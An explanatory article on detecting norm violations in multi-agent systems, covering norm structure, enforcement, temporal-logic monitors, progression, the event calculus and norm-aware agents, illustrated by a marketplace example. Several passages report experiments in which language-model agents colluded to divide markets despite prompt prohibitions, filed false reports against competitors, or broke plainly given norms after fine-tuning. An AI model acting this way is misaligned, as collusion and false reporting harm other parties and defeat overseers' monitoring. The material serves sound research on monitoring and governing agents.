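# Detecting norm violations and compliance in multi-agent systems: what agents do themselves and what shared infrastructure does

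## What is a norm in a multi-agent system, and why must anyone check that it is kept?

A norm in a multi-agent system is a rule that says what software agents must, may or must not do in given circumstances, and that the agents can break. Norm monitoring means checking whether they kept it. Researchers study this in the field of normative multi-agent systems, which has drawn on law, sociology and economics since the 1990s. The field's questions have become practical now that companies and private users send agents built on language models into shared environments, where these agents compete and trade with agents from other makers.

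In this field, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, reacts to its surroundings and interacts with other agents. A multi-agent system is open when different parties build the agents and the agents may join or leave while it runs. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes a building as an open system in which occupants, owners and operators each have an agent acting for them, the membership changes, and nobody can assume a common goal. The parties in an open system usually cannot read each other's code, so its rules have to concern what agents visibly do.

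### A marketplace with two norms

Suppose buyer agents and seller agents trade in an online marketplace on behalf of people and firms. Their messages pass through the marketplace's gateway and their money through its payment service, though agents that have each other's email addresses can also email each other directly. The marketplace has two norms: a seller must ship within three days of payment, and no agent may ask a buyer to pay outside the marketplace.

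The shipping norm is an obligation and the payment norm is a prohibition. Permissions need to be stated less often. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) treats everything as permitted by default, with obligations and prohibitions as the exceptions, so a seller needs no rule to let it add a free gift. A written permission is mostly useful for making an exception to another norm. For example, a clause could give makers of custom furniture ten days to ship.

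Norms usually apply to roles, such as buyer or seller, and an agent becomes subject to them by taking up the role. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) includes in its survey an organisational model in which an agent receives responsibilities and capabilities with each role but stays free to ignore the organisation's goals or even rebel against them. *The Uses of Norms* (Singh, Arrott and colleagues) divides a role into qualifications, privileges and liabilities, and gives joining eBay as an example of taking up a role. A seller in the marketplace might need a verified bank account (a qualification), gain the power to list goods (a privilege) and become subject to the shipping norm (a liability).

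Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, distinguish norms from conventions, which are stable patterns that carry no obligation, such as seller agents all opening with a round-number price. Norms differ in who issues them and who monitors them. An authority issues legal norms, and a body with enforcement powers monitors them. Social norms emerge from interaction in a community, whose members monitor them. An agent holds moral norms for its own internal reasons and checks them itself; an outsider could check them only with access to the agent's internal state. Rational norms are standards of reasoning, such as the axioms of logic or the equilibria of a game. The marketplace's two norms are closest to legal norms, although a company issues them and they are more like a contract than a statute.

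### The parts of a norm, and its instances

Recent work on AI agents has taken up a grammar for institutional rules devised by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) lists five parts of a full rule: an attribute (who has to comply), a deontic (must, may or must not), an aim (the action), a condition (when) and an "or else" (the consequence of non-compliance). *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance framework by Pierucci and colleagues, distinguishes rules, which have an "or else", from norms, which don't. An instruction in a language model's prompt is only a norm under this definition, because it has no formal "or else". Most work on multi-agent systems uses "norm" for both.

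Computer scientists usually add a deadline. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes conditional norms with deadlines and sanctions as the common form, a compromise between expressive power and ease of reasoning. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, work with a programming language for norms in which the shipping norm would look roughly like this:

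```
norm ship: paid(Order, Seller)
  -> obligation(Seller, not cancelled(Order), shipped(Order), '3 days')
```

The part before the arrow is the condition that activates the obligation, here a payment. The four items in brackets are the agent that has to comply, a condition that must remain true for the obligation to stay in force, the state of affairs the agent must bring about, and the deadline. Once active, the obligation can end in three ways. If the parcel ships before the deadline, the seller has fulfilled the obligation. If the deadline comes first, the seller has violated it. If the buyer cancels the order before either happens, the obligation lapses without being fulfilled or violated.

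Strictly, a seller fulfils or violates a norm instance, which is the general norm applied to a particular agent at a particular time. Criado and Such define a norm as a triple ⟨deontic, condition, action⟩ with variables in it. An instance ⟨deontic, σ·action⟩ exists whenever some substitution σ of actual values for the variables makes the condition true in the current situation. Suppose a buyer pays seller 12 for order 7 on Tuesday. Substituting 12 for the seller and 7 for the order makes the condition true, so there is an instance requiring seller 12 to ship order 7. With the deadline added, seller 12 must ship it by Friday. A thousand paid orders yield a thousand instances, each with its own deadline, so seller 12 can keep the norm on order 7 and break it on order 8.

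The payment norm is a prohibition, so a single message asking a buyer for a bank transfer violates it immediately, but no single event shows that an agent has kept it. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) gives prohibitions a deadline too, and counts them as kept if the deadline passes without the forbidden action. The payment norm has no deadline, so the marketplace has to choose an end point, such as the completion of the order, to establish that an agent has complied.

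*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether the field's definition of a norm fits language models, because the definition presupposes a designed cognitive mechanism inside the agents, and researchers may not know what mechanism is at work in a language model. This is a reasonable concern for agents that are supposed to represent norms internally, but it matters less for monitoring. Monitoring compares payments, parcels and messages with a written rule, and the result doesn't depend on what kind of program produced them.

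### Making violations impossible, or reacting to them

Regimentation makes a violation impossible. For example, the gateway could delete any message that contains an outside payment link. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) gives the example of a web shop that will not deliver until the customer has agreed to a card payment. Enforcement leaves the violation possible and reacts once someone has detected it. If a designer could regiment everything, there would be no violations to detect, so monitoring is needed because regimentation has limits.

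A filter cannot enforce every norm. For example, it cannot make a parcel leave a warehouse. The marketplace can hold back the seller's money until the carrier scans the parcel, but this only changes the seller's incentives, and the parcel can still be late. Ghoroghi describes the same difficulty in buildings, where a controller can block a forbidden heating command but the temperature can still drift past its limit, so the proposal adds monitoring after the commands it permits. The gateway can enforce the payment norm on requests that pass through it, but an agent can bypass it by sending a request by email. Haynes and colleagues add that the operator may lack the resources to watch every agent strictly.

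Even where regimentation is possible, its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the deliverer waits while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms its condition. This would prevent deliveries of damaged goods, but everybody would have to be at home for every delivery. Violations can also be useful. A seller agent that learns on Wednesday that a batch of chargers is a fire risk ought to miss Friday's deadline. Haynes and colleagues argue more generally that limits on autonomy do the most harm where agents run into problems the designer did not foresee. Grossi and colleagues observe that a reputation system depends on violations being possible. If no seller can ship late, buyers can't use punctuality to judge which sellers to trust.

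Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a few norms and enforce the rest, which they write as

Implement(S) = Enforce(S ∖ Regiment(S))

where S is the set of norms to put into effect. Enforcement itself takes the form of more norms. A check norm obliges someone to look for violations, and a reaction norm obliges someone to respond. Agents can break those as well, and then somebody has to check the checker. At a chess tournament a committee stands behind the referee. For electronic institutions Grossi and colleagues thought one level would do, because the designer programs the referee, though they conceded in a footnote that hiring outside agents for the job would upset this. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, have since studied simulations in which language-model agents report one another, and some of those agents filed false reports to get rid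 of competitors.

### Why a written norm is not enough

An agent that can read a rule may still break it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the governance framework of the same name, tested pairs of language-model agents that played competing firms. Each firm chose how much of several goods to produce, prices followed from total supply, and the firms could gain by quietly dividing the market between them. With no governance, severe collusion appeared in half of the runs. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs when a program checked the public market results for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six combinations of models. The program's condition introduced detection, penalties and public notice together, so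 the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, but the penalties could not have been applied without detection.

Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned models on bad advice and insecure code, then had them act as marketers, chatbot services and fishing firms. Their prompts included norms and explicit instructions to follow them. These agents broke the norms at substantially higher rates than agents trained on good advice and secure code. Half of each simulated population was bad by design, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. It does show that training on an unrelated subject can produce an agent that breaks rules it was plainly given, and a marketplace operator could not tell this from the prompt.

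The operator needs to know when agents comply with a norm as well as when they violate it. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists both rewards and punishments among the properties of a norm. Yan and colleagues even count rewards as sanctions, though the term usually means a penalty for a violation. Rewarding a seller for punctual shipping requires establishing that it shipped on time. A seller's reputation depends on how many obligations it has kept as well as how many it has broken, since two late parcels are a much worse record in three orders than in three thousand. Closing a contract also requires a finding of compliance, because the payment service releases the money it holds for order 7 when seller 12 has met the obligation. The absence of a detected violation is not enough for any of these purposes, because the monitor may have missed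 one.

### The work of detection, and who does it

A monitor is anything that compares observed behaviour with norms and gives a verdict. It depends on observers, such as a message log, a sensor or a witness, which report what happened but not whether it broke a norm. Their reports, in order, form the trace that the monitor examines, often using automata or temporal logic. Other tasks accompany monitoring, and in an open system different parties may carry them out.

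| Function | Shipping norm, order 7 | Payment norm |
|---|---|---|
| Making norms known | Seller 12 receives the three-day rule when it registers | Every agent receives the ban on joining |
| Observing | The payment service reports the payment, the carrier reports its scan of the parcel | The gateway keeps messages, the buyer's agent keeps its own email |
| Recognising an instance | Tuesday's payment puts seller 12 under an obligation until Friday | An agent that deals with a buyer comes under the ban for that order |
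| Giving a verdict | A scan by Friday means compliance, no scan means violation | A request for a bank transfer means violation, an order that closes without one means compliance |
| Recording | The log gains the order number, the times and the verdict | The log gains the message, its sender and the verdict |
| Explaining | The seller can read that payment came on Tuesday and no scan followed by Friday | The sender can read which sentence amounted to a request |
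| Passing the case on for a response | A refund or penalty procedure starts | A suspension procedure starts |

Yan and colleagues divide the work into broader roles and cover more of what follows detection. A detector perceives actions that a norm regulates, and an evaluator decides whether they comply and which sanction fits. An executor applies the sanction, a controller monitors whether it worked, and a legislator revises the norms based on experience.

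Criado and Such sort existing proposals by who does the monitoring. In agent monitoring, the parties to an interaction, or other agents observing it, watch for violations and fulfilments. For example, the buyer's agent might count the days since payment. In the approach of Singh and colleagues, each participant's agent updates the state of every relevant norm whenever it sends or receives a message, so that it can tell whether both sides are complying. A norm-aware agent represents norms explicitly and weighs them in its decisions. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), such an agent should identify the relevant norms, detect compliance or violation, and decide whether to follow the norms. The drawback of agent monitoring, according to Criado and Such, is that the agents' programmers have to build all of this themselves.

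In infrastructural monitoring, software that all the agents share and none of them owns checks whether agents comply with norms. Criado and Such describe a progression from designs with a single institutional monitor, which works less well as the number of agents grows, to designs that spread the monitoring over several components. With either design, a seller agent with no norm-handling code can trade in the marketplace, and the marketplace can still detect whether the seller's parcels went out on time.

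The marketplace operator already has payment records and carrier scans, so the infrastructure can check the shipping norm on its own. But if a seller requests outside payment by email, only the buyer's agent receives the request. Some evidence may still appear inside the system. Criado and Such give the example of black-market deals, which authorities cannot observe directly, although they can observe the money laundering that follows. In the marketplace, the evidence might be a run of orders that buyers cancel soon after their first contact with the same seller.

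## How is a norm checked against what agents do?

A monitor checks a norm by recording the state of each norm instance and updating it as events arrive. An instance starts out inactive and then becomes active, and its state is final once it is fulfilled, violated or cancelled. Several techniques can compute these changes. They give the same results on a norm as simple as the shipping norm, but they differ in which norms they can express, how soon they reach a verdict and how much computation they need.

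### The life of a norm instance

The table shows two possible runs of order 7. In both, the buyer pays on Tuesday 3 March, so seller 12 has until midnight at the end of Friday.

| Time | On-time run | State | Late run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 March, 18:05 | Buyer places order 7 | Not yet active | Buyer places order 7 | Not yet active |
| Tue 3 March, 09:12 | Payment service confirms payment | Active | Payment service confirms payment | Active |
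| Wed 4 March, 11:30 | Seller 12 prints a shipping label | Active | Seller 12 prints a shipping label | Active |
| Thu 5 March, 16:40 | Carrier scans the parcel | Fulfilled | Seller 12 tells the buyer that the parcel has left | Active |
| Fri 6 March, 24:00 | Deadline passes | Fulfilled | Deadline passes | Violated |
| Mon 9 March, 10:20 | Carrier delivers the parcel | Fulfilled | Carrier scans the parcel | Violated |

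If the buyer had cancelled on Wednesday, the instance would have ended that day as cancelled. In the late run, the passing of the deadline decides the outcome, not an action by any agent. The monitor therefore also needs a clock, because if it reacted only to messages and scans, it would still list order 7 as active on Sunday.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, write such an obligation as (cond, O(φ), d, san), where cond is the activating condition, φ is what the agent must bring about, d is the deadline and san is the sanction. A prohibition has P(φ) in place of O(φ). The agent violates it if φ occurs before d and complies if d comes first, whereas for an obligation these outcomes are reversed.

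Monday's late scan cannot undo the violation, but it may count towards complying with another norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days or, if they fail to do so, pay it with 5 percent interest within 15 days. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty norm, in which violating the first obligation activates the second. The marketplace could similarly require a seller that misses Friday's deadline to ship by Tuesday and refund the delivery charge. A monitor can treat this second obligation as a new instance with its own deadline.

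### From raw events to the terms of the norm

The shipping norm refers to shipping, but the carrier reports that a depot machine scanned a barcode. A "counts as" rule connects the two. Its form, "X counts as Y in context C", comes from the philosopher John Searle's account of how institutions create facts. In the marketplace, a scan counts as shipping if the barcode belongs to order 7 and the carrier is on the approved list. Printing a label does not count, and neither does the seller's message that the parcel has left, so order 7 stayed active on Thursday in the late run.

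InstAL, one of the frameworks in Alechina and colleagues' survey, specifies an institution using two relations. The generation relation turns an observed event, such as a scan, into institutional events, such as a shipment. The consequence relation determines which facts start or stop being true after each event. Together with the current facts, the two relations determine the next set of facts. InstAL translates them into a logic program, so a designer can test the rules before any agent joins.

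Rules of the same form can express the norm itself. In a library example from Alechina, Dastani and Logan, the facts book(a) and late(a) together count as the violation viol₁, which leads to the fact "fined". The monitor applies such rules to the current facts until no new facts follow.

The choice of rule determines which mistakes the monitor will make. If a scan counts as shipping, a seller can meet the norm by sending an empty box. If only delivery counts, the seller is held responsible for the carrier's delays. Some terms require more interpretation than "shipped". For example, a designer might use a language model to judge whether the sentence "my cousin can take a transfer" counts as a request for outside payment.

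### Finite state machines

Once events are in the terms of the norm, the simplest monitor is a finite state machine. It has a set of events Σ, a set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a function δ that gives the next state for each state and event, and a function λ that gives the verdict attached to each state. For the shipping norm, δ has four entries that change anything:

```
δ(not yet active, paid)  = active
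δ(active, shipped)       = fulfilled
δ(active, deadline)      = violated
δ(active, cancelled)     = cancelled
```

All other events leave the state unchanged. For each order, the marketplace runs one copy of the machine and stores only the current state and the deadline. Processing each event takes one table lookup, however long the history is.

A designer can write this machine by hand, but if the norm has several conditions and exceptions, the machine becomes long and easy to get wrong. Researchers therefore prefer to write a formula and generate the machine from it.

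### Temporal logic with three verdicts

The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. It describes sequences of states, each of which makes certain basic statements true. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), it has operators for time:

- X φ: φ is true in the next state.
- φ U ψ: ψ comes true at some point, and φ is true in every state before that.
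- F φ: φ is true now or at some later point.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later point.

Let s mean that order 7 ships and d mean that its deadline has passed. From the moment of payment, the obligation is ¬d U s, which means that the order must ship and the deadline must not pass before it does. LTL has no dates, so a clock has to determine when d becomes true.

LTL defines truth for infinite sequences, whereas a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by using three verdicts. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

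- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ;
- false, if uσ satisfies φ for no infinite continuation σ;
- undecided, otherwise.

They argue that two verdicts would mislead. On Wednesday seller 12 has neither kept nor broken the norm, but a monitor with two verdicts would have to report one or the other. With three, the monitor reports "undecided" until an event settles the question, then "true" or "false", and that final verdict never changes.

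These definitions also show which norms a monitor can settle. In the table, r means that an agent requests outside payment, and p means that a buyer pays.

| Rule | Formula | When is it seen kept? | When is it seen broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never request outside payment | G ¬r | Never | At the first request |
| Ship order 7 at some time | F s | When it ships | Never |
| Ship order 7 by the deadline | ¬d U s | When it ships | When the deadline passes first |
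| Every payment leads to a shipment at some time | G(p → F s) | Never | Never |

A seller that has behaved perfectly for ten years could still request a bank transfer tomorrow. The verdict on G ¬r therefore remains undecided, because one continuation of the trace breaks the rule and another keeps it. A finite trace can prove that a prohibition with no end date was violated, but not that it will always be kept. For F s, a finite trace can prove compliance once the parcel ships, but never a violation, because the parcel might still leave tomorrow however long the buyer has waited. No finite trace can prove either compliance with the last rule or a violation of it, because an overdue parcel may still ship and another payment may always follow.

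Such formulas are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues took 97 LTL formulas from a published survey of software specifications and generated a monitor for each. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state whose verdict is always undecided. The proportion may be different among norms for agents. A marketplace operator could run the same test on a draft rule. If the monitor has only that one state, the rule needs a deadline or an end date before anyone can monitor it. Replacing G ¬r with ¬r U e, where e is the closing of the order, gives the payment norm a point at which a seller has complied.

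The formula ¬d U (s ∨ c), where c means that the buyer cancels, is true whether the order ships or the buyer cancels it. The marketplace should release money to the seller only if the order shipped, so the monitor must also record which happened.

### Generating the machine, and its cost

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor from two Büchi automata, machines that accept or reject infinite sequences. One accepts the sequences that satisfy φ and the other those that satisfy ¬φ. The construction marks every state from which an accepting infinite run is still possible, then treats both automata as machines for finite traces. The verdict is false if the automaton for φ can no longer reach a marked state, true if the automaton for ¬φ can no longer reach one, and undecided while both can. Finally, the construction makes the two automata deterministic, combines them and merges equivalent states.

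In one of their worked examples, a program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. They write this rule as ¬spawn U init, which has the same form as the shipping norm. The resulting machine has three states, one for each verdict.

In the worst case, translating an LTL formula of length n into a Büchi automaton produces exponentially many states, and making that automaton deterministic increases the number exponentially again, to the order of 2^(2^n). For n = 5, 2^(2^n) is over four billion. No algorithm can avoid this growth for every LTL formula, because some formulas need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size.

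In practice, the monitors were much smaller than the worst case. For the 54 formulas that a monitor could settle, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the second exponential increase in size. Their program keeps the automata nondeterministic and tracks the set of states each could currently be in, so it computes only the parts that the trace reaches.

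Monitoring takes even more computing resources if the order of events is uncertain, for example when the gateway and the carrier keep separate logs without a common clock. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) studies monitors that must give the same verdict for every ordering of independent events. For the logic it uses, the size of the monitor is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it. A marketplace that timestamps every event with one clock can still use the ordinary monitor construction.

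### Progression

Progression avoids building a machine. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied from the next state on. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give a rule for each operator. Here σ is the set of statements true in the current state:

```
P(p, σ)      = true if p is in σ, otherwise false
P(¬φ, σ)     = ¬P(φ, σ)
P(φ ∨ ψ, σ)  = P(φ, σ) ∨ P(ψ, σ)
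P(X φ, σ)    = φ
P(φ U ψ, σ)  = P(ψ, σ) ∨ (P(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ))
P(F φ, σ)    = P(φ, σ) ∨ F φ
P(G φ, σ)    = P(φ, σ) ∧ G φ
```

Applied to ¬d U s, the rules reproduce the two runs of order 7:

- Wednesday, neither s nor d: false ∨ (true ∧ (¬d U s)), which simplifies to ¬d U s. The obligation carries over unchanged.
- Thursday in the on-time run, s: true ∨ (true ∧ (¬d U s)), which simplifies to true.
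- Friday in the late run, d without s: false ∨ (false ∧ (¬d U s)), which simplifies to false.

The monitor can also start from the general rule G(p → (¬d U s)). Until the buyer pays, progression returns the same formula. When the buyer pays on Tuesday, it returns (¬d U s) ∧ G(p → (¬d U s)), where the part before the ∧ is the norm instance that the payment created. When order 7 ships, that part becomes true and disappears, leaving the general rule. The general rule can never evaluate to true, because another payment is always possible.

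In *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*, Cranefield and Winikoff apply progression to expectations, which include norms, promises and regularities an agent has learned. In their example, a customer who has placed an order (o) should not place another until it has paid (p). The rule is o → Exp(X(¬o U p)), where Exp marks something that agents expect but cannot count on. In a trace of four states, the customer orders in the first, does nothing relevant in the second, pays in the third and orders again in the fourth. The first order creates the expectation X(¬o U p). Progression turns it into ¬o U p in the second state and leaves it unchanged in the third, where the payment fulfils it. The order in the fourth state creates a new expectation.

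The method depends on simplifying formulas. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) points out that without simplification, even the trivial formula G(true) becomes true ∧ G(true) and grows with every step. Bauer and Falcone found that a few practical rules usually keep formulas small, though some still grow exponentially.

Simplification also affects whether verdicts arrive on time. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a proof assistant to prove that progression gives exactly the three verdicts defined above, provided that the monitor recognises every formula that is always true or always false. The formula (X a) ∨ (X ¬a) is always true, since a will either hold in the next state or not, but a monitor with only simple rewriting rules reports it as undecided until one more state has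 arrived. Exact evaluation is PSPACE-complete, according to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), which means that no efficient general algorithm for it is known. The same paper describes a polynomial-time evaluation that fails to recognise some formulas that are always true or always false. Ordinary simplification with true and false is enough for norms like ¬d U s, so the marketplace could use it without delaying verdicts.

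Progression takes more computation per event than a ready-made machine. But it lets the operator change the formula while the system runs, as *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) notes. This would suit a marketplace that often revises its rules.

### The event calculus and expectations

The event calculus is a logical language for reasoning about how events change facts over time. A fact that can start and stop being true is called a fluent. Initiates(e, f, T) means that event e at time T makes fluent f true, and Terminates(e, f, T) means that it makes f false. HoldsAt(f, T) is true if some earlier event initiated f and no event has terminated it since. With times in days, B for the buyer, S for the seller, O for the order and D for the deadline, the shipping norm becomes:

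```
Initiates(pay(B,S,O), owes(S,B,O,T+3), T)
Initiates(ship(S,O), kept(S,O), T)      if HoldsAt(owes(S,B,O,D), T) and T ≤ D
Initiates(tick, broken(S,O), T)         if HoldsAt(owes(S,B,O,D), T) and T > D
Terminates(ship(S,O), owes(S,B,O,D), T)    if T ≤ D
Terminates(cancel(B,O), owes(S,B,O,D), T)  if T ≤ D
Terminates(tick, owes(S,B,O,D), T)         if T > D
```

Here tick is a signal from the clock. Unlike LTL, this notation has variables and real times, so one set of rules covers every order and the deadline is written as a number. The marketplace can also query the past, for example to find out which obligations seller 12 had on Thursday at noon.

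The fluent owes(S,B,O,D) is a social commitment, in which a debtor (here the seller) commits to a creditor (the buyer) to bring something about. ComMon monitors such commitments between agents at run time. Designers write the commitments in the reactive event calculus, which extends the language above and which ComMon uses to handle deadlines in real time. Its display has one row per commitment, with coloured bars that show the commitment's state over time. Next to the rows is a history of agents' messages and actions and of events such as clock ticks. A related tool, jREC, updates the fluents as each event comes in.

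SCIFF, a logic-programming language, takes a slightly different approach. Its rules derive expectations from events, and a proof procedure compares them with what then happens. A positive expectation requires an event to occur and a negative one requires it not to. In simplified notation, the marketplace's norms would be:

```
happened(pay(B,S,O), T)   → expected(ship(S,O), T1) and T1 ≤ T+3
                            or expected(cancel(B,O), T1) and T1 ≤ T+3
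happened(contact(S,B), T) → expected_not(ask_outside_payment(S,B), T1) and T1 > T
```

The SOCS-SI tool applies this procedure to the messages agents exchange and to other events. It doesn't need access to the agents' internals, so it suits an open system.

### Norms about states and norms about actions

Some norms concern the state of the system and others concern what agents do. Alechina, Dastani and Logan give as examples a ban on more than eight people being in a lift and a ban on more than three schoolchildren entering a shop together. Anyone can check the first by looking into the lift, but the second requires someone watching the door, because five children inside the shop may have come in one at a time.

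When observations are incomplete, norms about states are usually easier to check than norms about actions. The shipping norm is mainly about a state, because it requires the parcel to be on its way by Friday and leaves the method to the seller. If the monitor misses a scan, the carrier's later records will still show that the parcel left. The payment norm is about an action, and a missed request for outside payment may leave no record.

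The current state alone is not always enough to detect a violation. An unshipped parcel on Saturday is a violation if the buyer paid on Tuesday, but not if the buyer paid on Friday. Alechina, Dastani and Logan therefore evaluate norms with deadlines on the path that led to a state. The marketplace can also store the payment date with the order, so that the current state includes the relevant history. It can record events in the same way. If a request for outside payment initiates the fluent has_asked(S), a ban on making the request can be expressed as a ban on states where has_asked(S) holds.

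In 2013 Alechina and colleagues knew of no system in which a designer could specify both norms about states and norms about actions. Frameworks modelled on organisations, such as OperA and MOISE+, used norms about states, while those modelled on institutions, such as InstAL, used norms about actions. Alechina, Dastani and Logan later described the THOMAS architecture, in which the conditions of a norm can refer to actions and optionally to states.

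### Checking before, during and after a run

Model checking tests a norm before the system runs by determining whether any possible run would break it. This requires a complete model of the system, and in an open marketplace nobody has one for other people's agents. The state space also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten states each already have ten billion joint states. For LTL, the running time is proportional to the size of this model and exponential in the length of the formula. For computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, it is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula.

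The operator can still check its own components and rules in advance, for example by testing whether agents can comply with all the norms at once. If a safety rule required sellers to hold batteries for five days before shipping, this test would reveal the conflict with the three-day rule.

A monitor that checks a norm during a run examines only the trace that occurs, so it needs neither the agents' code nor a model of them, but it can't establish anything about runs that have not happened. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) proposes using this kind of monitoring together with model checking.

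Checking after a run uses the same techniques on a stored log, but the auditor has to avoid hindsight. Seller 12 had not fulfilled anything on Tuesday, yet ¬d U s is already true on that day in the complete log of the on-time run, because the log contains Thursday's scan. Cranefield and Winikoff prevent this error with an operator that cuts the trace off at the state being examined. An expectation counts as fulfilled in a state only if the states up to that point prove it, and as violated only if they prove its negation. The replay then dates the compliance to Thursday, as a monitor running at the time would have done.

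## What can agents detect by themselves?

An agent can check its own conduct, that of the party it is dealing with, or that of agents whose dealings do not involve it. What it can detect depends mostly on which messages and events it observes. The table applies this to four things seller 12 might do, assuming that every agent knows both marketplace norms and that none can access the marketplace's records.

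| What seller 12 does | Seller 12 itself | The buyer's agent | A bystander, such as a rival seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships order 7 on Monday instead of Friday | Can foresee it from its own schedule | Needs the carrier's tracking data to detect it | Misses it |
| Emails the buyer to ask for a bank transfer | Can detect it before sending | Detects it on arrival | Misses it |
| Asks for bank transfers in a public listing | Can detect it before publishing | Detects it | Detects it |
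| Ships one order in five late | Can detect every case | Sees only its own orders | Learns of it only if buyers complain in public |

### An agent checking itself

Seller 12 has access to its own emails, packing schedule and plans, so it can detect a violation before committing it. To do this, it needs the norm in a form it can compare with its plans, an estimate of how long each plan takes, and a list of each plan's effects.

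N-2APL is a programming language for norm-aware agents that puts these pieces together. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) presented it in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*. It belongs to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) family of languages, in which a programmer writes out an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, and the agent selects among the plans as it runs. When a norm begins to apply, an external organisation (in the marketplace, the operator's software) sends the agent a notice such as

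```
obligation(seller12, shipped(order7), Friday, late_fee)
```

The agent then adds shipping order 7 to its goals, with Friday as the deadline. It prioritizes this goal according to how much it wants to avoid the late fee, and places no other value on compliance. The agent also compares each prohibition with the listed effects of its plans. It drops a plan that would violate a prohibition if avoiding the sanction matters more to it than the goal the plan serves. If seller 12 ranks saving the marketplace's commission above avoiding suspension, it keeps its plan to ask for a bank transfer.

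Obligations also compete with goals for time. Some plans, which N-2APL calls atomic, cannot overlap with one another, like packing jobs at a single bench. The agent goes through its atomic plans from the highest priority to the lowest, and adds a plan to the schedule only if every scheduled plan π still satisfies

now + (remaining time of π and of all plans scheduled before it) ≤ deadline of π

Suppose on Wednesday morning seller 12 has 20 hours of packing time left before the carrier's last collection on Friday. It owes two large orders, 7 and 8. It also wants to finish a sample kit that could win a major customer, and it ranks finishing the kit above avoiding late fees.

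| Plan | Hours needed | Due after (hours) | Would finish after (hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample kit | 16 | 18 | 16 | Scheduled |
| Order 7 | 6 | 20 | 22 | Dropped |
| Order 8 | 3 | 20 | 19 | Scheduled |

Seller 12 can therefore detect on Wednesday that it will violate the shipping norm on order 7, while an external monitor has to wait until Friday's deadline passes. The violation is also a choice, because without the kit the seller could pack both orders in nine hours.

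An N-2APL agent drops a plan that cannot meet its deadline, because it will incur the sanction anyway. If seller 12 worked this way and could not meet the deadline for order 7, it would never ship the order, which is worse for the buyer than a late parcel. A contrary-to-duty norm, which applies once another norm has been violated, would give the seller a reason to pack the order if it set a second deadline.

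The agent ranks goals and sanctions without adding them up, so it prefers achieving one goal to avoiding any number of lower-ranked sanctions. Alechina and colleagues accept this because it keeps scheduling fast, with the time needed growing with the square of the number of plans. If the agent had to maximise a sum of numerical values, finding the best schedule would be NP-complete, and no efficient method is known for all cases of such problems. However, the agent may violate more norms than it has to. Suppose three obligations are equally important and the first clashes with each of the other two. The agent may fulfil the first and break the other two, even though it could have broken only the first.

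Prohibitions with real-time deadlines would also make scheduling intractable, so prohibitions in N-2APL stay in force indefinitely. Unlike a monitor, an agent that is only planning its actions doesn't need an end point for the payment norm. N-2APL also assumes that every plan's duration is fixed and known in advance. If seller 12's label printer broke on Friday afternoon, the agent would violate the norm on an order it had expected to ship on time.

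The more recent *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, handles a wider range of choices. It turns each norm into a small tree of options: violate it, comply with it (taking extra steps if necessary), or carry on because it does not apply. In the paper's example, a passenger must have a ticket or risk a fine. The ticket costs 1 unit, and the agent puts the expected cost of the fine at 1.5. Each agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it regards spending on public services. An agent with a factor of 0.5 treats the ticket as costing 0.5 and buys it, while an agent with a factor of 2 treats it as costing 2 and rides without one. Both agents know the rule and the fine, so an outsider would need to know the factor to tell them apart.

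BDI agents can recognise a forbidden action in their plans, but avoiding a forbidden state is harder because BDI platforms do not normally look ahead to check whether a course of action will lead to one. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead, so that a rule against being on a train without a ticket becomes a rule against boarding without a ticket. They concede that the two rules are not equivalent, but say the substitution often works.

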